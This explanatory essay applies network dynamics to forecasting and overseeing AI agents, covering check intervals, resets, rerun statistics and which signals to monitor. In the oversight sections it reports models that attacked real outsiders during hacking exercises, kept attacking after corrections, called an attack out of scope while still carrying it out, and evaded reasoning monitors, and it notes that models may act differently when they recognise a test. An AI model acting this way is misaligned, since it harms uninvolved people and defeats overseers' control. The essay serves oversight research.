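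Min and colleagues found the same in larger networks. In random networks of 20 units, the long-run shares they calculated from the transition probabilities almost perfectly matched simulations with rare random flips. Across 17 models of biological networks, the shares often differed from the basin sizes, and some attractors with large basins had a share of zero. In the random networks, a higher growth factor also made a network less likely to return to the same attractor after a flip.

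We can apply the method to an agent with two patterns, normal work and a repetitive loop. Suppose each disturbance moves a working agent into the loop with a probability of 2 percent, and moves a looping agent back to work with a probability of 8 percent. In the long run, the moves in both directions must balance:

0.02 × share working = 0.08 × share looping

The agent therefore works 80 percent of the time and loops the other 20 percent. If it starts out working, the probability that it is looping after n disturbances is 0.2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 13 percent after 10 disturbances and almost 20 percent after 50. The influence of the starting pattern falls to a tenth after about 22 disturbances, which gives a forecast horizon for the attractor. Beyond that horizon, we can forecast little more than the long-run shares.

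A short test of this agent would be misleading, because in two thirds of test runs with 20 disturbances, the agent would never leave normal work.

The calculation assumes that disturbances are rare enough for the agent to settle between them, and that the transition probabilities don't change. Farid's repetition loops violate the second assumption, because they get harder to leave the longer they last. We would need separate probabilities for new and long-running loops.

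### Success rates and task length

The best-studied forecasts for agents are of how often, on average, they complete tasks of a given length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This chance is called the hazard, and a constant hazard makes success decline exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, its success rate on tasks of t hours is 0.5ᵗ. It then reaches 80 percent at

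t = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 hours

or about 19 minutes. When a task is twice as long, the success rate is squared, so the agent completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

We would expect a constant hazard if a task has many steps that must all succeed and the risk of an error per minute never changes. If the agent repairs half of its errors at every stage, the hazard is half as large but still constant. The hazard would rise during a task if mistakes led to further mistakes, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. It would fall if the agent became more reliable as it went on, for example because it had written tests that caught later errors.

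Early data did not quite fit Ord's constant-hazard model. The model predicts that 80 percent horizons are 3.1 times shorter than 50 percent horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them four to six times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that the hazard probably falls during a task. Ord was persuaded by a new analysis that used a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is e^(−(t/s)ᵏ) and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The best fit for agents was a k of about 0.6.

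*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which a task's length measures its difficulty rather than its number of steps. As with chess ratings, the chance of success depends on the agent's strength relative to the task's difficulty. In the simplest version, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on t-hour tasks at a rate of 1/(1 + t).

The three curves agree at one hour by construction, but give different forecasts elsewhere:

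| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Length as difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length for 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Length for 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The forecasts for 99 percent success differ by a factor of 17, and there is little data to choose between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99 percent horizon accurately would require many more tasks, all of them very short. METR (2026) notes that even the 80 percent horizons are not fully independent measurements, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 percent horizons.

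### Does the hazard change during a task?

The newest data from real work also show success falling more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents that work for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length squares the success rate, which would give only about 21 percent for the longer tasks. In March, the rates were 23 and 13 percent, and the same calculation gives about 5 percent for the longer tasks.

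However, this could happen even if the hazard were constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. The success rate halves with every 15 minutes of task length for hard tasks, and with every four hours for easy ones. The agent then completes 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the one-hour rate would imply only 20 percent at two hours. The overall rate falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from easy tasks.

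The agents succeeded at 79 percent of OpenAI's tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proves that curves of success against length cannot rule out a constant or rising hazard when they fall this slowly, and shows how repeated runs can provide the missing information.

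In the example with easy and hard tasks, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36 percent of the time, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. The two must match if the hazard is constant within each task, because two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are more likely to both succeed than one two-hour run is to succeed. If the hazard falls, they are less likely to.

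Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public records, which include about 41,600 runs in an older release and 24,000 in a newer one. The main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The data suggested a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models in the older release. These results come from pairs of runs in different batches, because a fault shared by runs in the same batch could make the hazard seem to rise.

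The results were weaker in the newer release, where the same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five strong models with enough data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, the comparison pointed to a rising hazard for none of ten models. Ord's argument for a falling hazard has thus lost its main support, but the evidence for a rising hazard is not yet convincing.

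Zhao's comparison assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. But difficulty for AI may not be proportional to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose steadily at other lengths. An agent that completes 70 percent of 30-minute tasks might therefore reach 80 percent only on tasks shorter than 2 minutes. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

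Forecasts based on a benchmark can be even less accurate for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. A forecast for a particular agent should therefore start from its success rate on the kind of work it will do.

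To find out whether the hazard changes, experimenters could take one long task, stop it at several points, and run each shortened version many times. Zhao suggests also inserting errors on purpose. If the agent then fails more often in later steps that don't depend on the inserted error, its mistakes are compounding. If it usually finds and repairs the error, the experiment measures recovery directly.

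## Using the regime to plan oversight

An overseer has to check separately whether disturbances spread and whether the behavior is acceptable. In an ordered system, small disturbances die out, including small corrections, so an agent that has settled into a harmful routine may go back to it after every warning. A chaotic writing assistant might produce a completely different draft after a single changed comma, and all of those drafts might be fine.

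| | Acceptable behavior | Harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances die out | Occasional checks are enough while conditions stay similar | Small corrections fade, so the overseer may have to stop or reset the agent |
| Disturbances spread | Limit what the agent can do, not how it words things | Check often and step in early |

An incident in July 2026 shows how a harmful pattern can survive correction. During a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed the run from just before the attack, this time with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier steps that the model was working from. With 16 edits indicating that the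 target was a real outsider, the model still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Asking the model about the attack could not replace monitoring its actions. After about four edits, more than half of its answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before.

### Starting tests from states the agent reaches in use

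A test can miss such a pattern if it starts from the wrong state. Boolean models of cells are slightly more fragile on their attractors than on the way to them, and for agents the starting state can matter much more. AISI also ran models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code to an outsider in these exercises, but it frequently attacked when Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the Mythos 5 incident with it in control.

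The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.5, which was continuing an attack that another model had prepared. In an assessment of four similar incidents, Anthropic warns that a resumed model may misbehave partly because the earlier steps already contain misbehavior. So resumed runs are good for measuring how long a pattern lasts, but we need runs with ordinary starts to measure how often it begins, because resumed runs exaggerate that rate. If a pattern begins once in 1,000 normal steps and lasts 100 steps on average, the agent spends about 9 percent of its steps in that pattern.

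### How often to check

If damage grows, checks have to be closer together than the time it takes to go from noticeable to intolerable. We can adapt the horizon formula for this. Let d be the smallest amount of damage that a check would notice, D the largest amount we can tolerate, and g the growth factor. The longest safe interval is

T = ln(D/d)/ln g

Suppose a check can detect an error in a large team of agents once five agents have it, and we can tolerate 50 affected agents. If the number of affected agents grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, we have about 24 rounds between checks. With a factor of 1.5 we have fewer than six, and with 2.5 about two and a half. Detecting the error when only one agent has it would add about four rounds at a growth factor of 1.5. The interval between checks should be shorter than these figures because the overseer needs time to react and some errors spread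 faster than average.

A stable bad pattern, such as endlessly repeating a failed fix, calls for a different calculation because the damage doesn't grow. It just costs the same amount at every step until someone notices. Let r be the chance per step that the pattern starts, c its cost per step, and k the cost of one check. A pattern that starts at a random moment lasts T/2 steps on average before the next check, so the total cost per step is about k/T + rcT/2. This is lowest when

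T = √(2k/(rc))

If a check costs $2, an undetected bad pattern costs $1 per step, and one bad pattern occurs per 10,000 steps, the best interval between checks is 200 steps. If checks become four times as expensive, we should run them half as often.

Varying the interval between checks slightly helps reveal cycles. The three-unit network alternates between 001 and 010, but anyone who checks only every second step will think it isn't changing.

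Neither formula works for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, because no interval is short enough. The software has to require approval before the agent takes such an action.

### Resets and shorter memory

Clearing an agent's context removes a disturbance stored there, but not a wrong line in the agent's file of notes. It also removes useful history, including which fixes have failed and what the user has forbidden. Clipping has the same drawback. In the injection tests, loops with clipped memory often returned to their old pattern after the inserted text had dropped out. If the old pattern is harmful and the inserted text is a correction, clipping can bring the harmful pattern back.

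The agent from the forecasting example spends 20 percent of its time in a repetitive loop if left alone. Resetting it to normal work after every ten disturbances reduces this to about 8 percent, which frees about 12 percent of its time. The resets are worthwhile only if the agent spends less time than that recovering what it has forgotten.

The effect of summarizing is harder to predict. Anthropic examined a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, and asked the model at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. The context was summarized twice during the run. After the first summary, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real effect fell from between 5 and 25 percent to nearly zero. After the second, it rose to about 40 percent. A summary can evidently strengthen or weaken a pattern, and we can't tell from a single run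 which is more common.

Going back to a saved state keeps more of the history, but the saved state has to be older than the disturbance. If errors typically go unnoticed for 300 steps, a state saved 100 steps ago will usually contain the error. Keeping several saved states of different ages is safer.

### Investigating an incident with repeated runs

When sampling is random, replaying a run once after something goes wrong shows only one of the possible outcomes.

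In another incident that Anthropic assessed, an internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. The original transcript alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the model stops once it realizes its target is real. At a 5.5 percent rate, it takes 53 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the model stop at least once.

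We can't tell from the low rate how long the attack would have gone on. If the model had a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But perhaps a few runs stop early and the others never do. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Longer reruns could show whether runs keep stopping at the same rate.

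Reruns from the same point also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. The standard correction is to divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reruns from each point and ρ is the correlation between reruns from the same point. With 50 reruns from each of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. Testing more points is usually better than rerunning the same ones more often.

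### How many trials it takes

Suppose we disturb an agent n times and never see a cascade, meaning a disturbance that grows beyond some size we have chosen. As with small basins, if the true rate of cascades is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a cascade. If we see one cascade, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out the same rate takes about 4,700 trials.

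Even a cascade rate of 1 in 1,000 disturbances may be too high. At that rate, an agent that meets 100 disturbances a day would have a cascade every ten days on average. A 95 percent chance of a year without one requires a rate below about 1.4 in a million, which would take around two million trials to establish. Limiting what a cascade can reach is more practical than testing on that scale.

In the AISI exercises, Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. A rate of 0.3 percent requires about 300 runs, or three for each of the 100 exercises. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If runs of the same exercise always turn out alike, there are only 100 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 3 percent.

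The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that newer Anthropic models recognize these exercises as alignment tests much more often than Mythos 5 did, so they might behave worse elsewhere. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but the stated reasons in its reasoning for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might have scored higher in a setting with fewer of them.

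A heavy-tailed system makes the problem worse, because the bound limits how often an avalanche passes the chosen size but not how far past it the avalanche goes. In the ordered network with a growth factor of 0.72, avalanches of at least 200 units are about 300 times rarer than those of at least 100, so if we have shown that the smaller ones are rare, we hardly have to worry about the larger ones. In a large critical network, avalanches of at least 200 units are only 1.4 times rarer than those of at least 100, so we still have to worry about them.

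The average avalanche size isn't a useful guide either. In a sample from a critical network, the largest avalanche dominates the average, and larger samples usually include a larger one. Ten times as many trials typically give an average about ten times as high, until the size of the network sets a limit. So an estimate of expected harm based on a few hundred trials will probably be too low.

### Where to look

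An overseer can't record and read everything an agent does. The September 2026 study *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* examines which few units of a Boolean network are most useful to watch.

The experiment uses 50 networks of 5,000 threshold units. A shock replaces the weights of all outgoing connections from 50 randomly chosen units with +1 or −1. Each network runs with each of ten different shocks, and also without a shock for comparison, which gives 11 cases. After 1,000 steps, a classifier receives the values of eight units, called reporters, and must identify which case produced them.

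These networks change from ordered to chaotic at about 4.2 inputs per unit. The shocked networks averaged 12.2, so they were on the chaotic side, where runs that start slightly differently eventually differ in about 20 percent of units. The study did not test shocks in ordered networks.

Watching the units that reacted most strongly worked better than watching random units, but a computer search found better sets. When every run began from a new random state, the eight most sensitive units were enough to identify the shock 70 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for eight random units and 94 percent for the best sets found by the search. Guessing would be right 9 percent of the time.

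Sensitive units do less well because they respond to most shocks and their readings vary from run to run. They show that a shock has happened, but not which one. The study calls a unit dormant if it keeps its usual value under most shocks and changes strongly under a few. The best sets of eight usually had four or five units that responded to most shocks, and the rest were mostly dormant. With dormant units alone, accuracy was only 55 percent, even when the eight chosen covered all ten shocks between them, because different shocks could set off the same units.

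A simple rule that adds one unit at a time did almost as well as the full search. Each time, it adds the unit that best separates the pairs of cases the current set is most likely to confuse. This gave 90 percent accuracy, while ranking the units individually by the same measure gave 58 percent. Choosing the units with the most connections was no better than choosing at random.

These accuracies somewhat overstate how well the classifier would diagnose a single run. For each case, it labeled about 50 snapshots from up to ten runs, and the most common label counted as its answer. It had also been given examples of every shock beforehand, so it could not have identified a new one.

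By analogy, an agent's overseer could combine a signal that varies constantly, such as the number of files changed per hour, with several that rarely vary, such as changes to permissions, connections to new outside addresses, and edits to the agent's own instructions. Finding the best combination would require deliberately disturbing the agent and comparing the logs.

It also seems wise to monitor the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new reasoning monitors on past incidents, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 upload because the model had written so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

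### Steering a network through a few units

If we know a Boolean network's rules, we can often control it as well as watch it. Holding a few well-chosen units at fixed values can move the whole network to the attractor we want.

Suppose we want to move the three-unit network from 000 to 111. Flipping B once gives 010, which only puts the network on its cycle. But if we hold B at 1 for one more step, C turns on, and from then on B and C keep each other on. A turns on next, and the network stays at 111 after we release B. This works from all eight states. Holding B at 0 for two steps takes the network to 000 from any state.

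The pair B = 1 and C = 1 is a stable motif, a group of values that keep one another in place. *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling* explains that once such a group is active, only direct interference with its own units can switch it off. Units like B that can activate a stable motif when we hold them fixed are called driver nodes. Biologists have used this kind of analysis to find key proteins in models of diseased cells.

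A feedback vertex set is a set of units that includes at least one from every feedback loop. If we hold all of these units fixed, the rest of the network has no loops, so the other units settle one after another into values that the held units determine. To reach a particular fixed point, we hold these units at their values in that fixed point. We can find such a set from the wiring without knowing the rules, but it may be larger than necessary. In the three-unit network, each unit takes input from both of the others, so the set needs two units.

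A control kernel is the smallest set of units that, when held at their values on a chosen attractor, brings the network to that attractor from every state. For the attractor 111, holding one unit, B, at 1 is enough. This works only because C follows an OR rule, so finding the kernel requires knowing the rules as well as the wiring.

None of these methods works directly on a language-model agent, because nobody has a list of short logical rules for the model, and the text, files and websites in the agent's state have no fixed wiring. The software around the model is easier to map. An overseer can list which agents read which files and who may change them, and can cut or control those connections.

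The difference between flipping a unit and holding it has a counterpart in agents. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the Mythos 5 run shortly before harmful actions. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90 percent of reruns. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55 percent, and with three turns, 40 percent. Repeating the reminder before every turn would be like holding the unit. This might work much better than a single reminder, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model would start to ignore repeated ones.

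Another option is to give the agent a better end state, such as a way to stop when its task is impossible. The internal research model began attacking outsiders after its assigned target had gone offline. When Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of finding the target gone. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to break into outside systems.

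### What developers and evaluators report

Evaluators of frontier models already publish some of the numbers that an overseer needs. UK AISI reports that it ran the challenge behind the July incident 122 times across several models, and that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 35 percent. At that rate, a single run of Mythos 5 would probably have shown no unsanctioned action, and a set of five runs would have shown none almost a third of the time.

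Reports on model capabilities often give counts too. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI as saying that a version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent.

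Broader safety reviews put less weight on repeated runs. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) ran no new experiments and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. That section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations: models might have hidden capabilities, their tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts. Variation between identical runs and the persistence of a bad pattern are not listed separately, though the last limitation comes close to covering them.

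Experience from real use can partly fill the gap. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) wrote that its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. Those weeks include a very large number of trials, so the 3/n bound for ordinary use should be low. But the bound covers only incidents that someone would have noticed, and it provides little evidence about unusual tasks that run for days.

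We know least about persistence. AISI followed its resumed Mythos 5 runs for up to 50 turns, and Anthropic followed its research model for up to ten actions after the point where it had originally stopped. The full run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software lasted nearly 1,900 actions. Tests this short can show that a pattern survives its first few corrections, but not whether it would last a thousand more actions.
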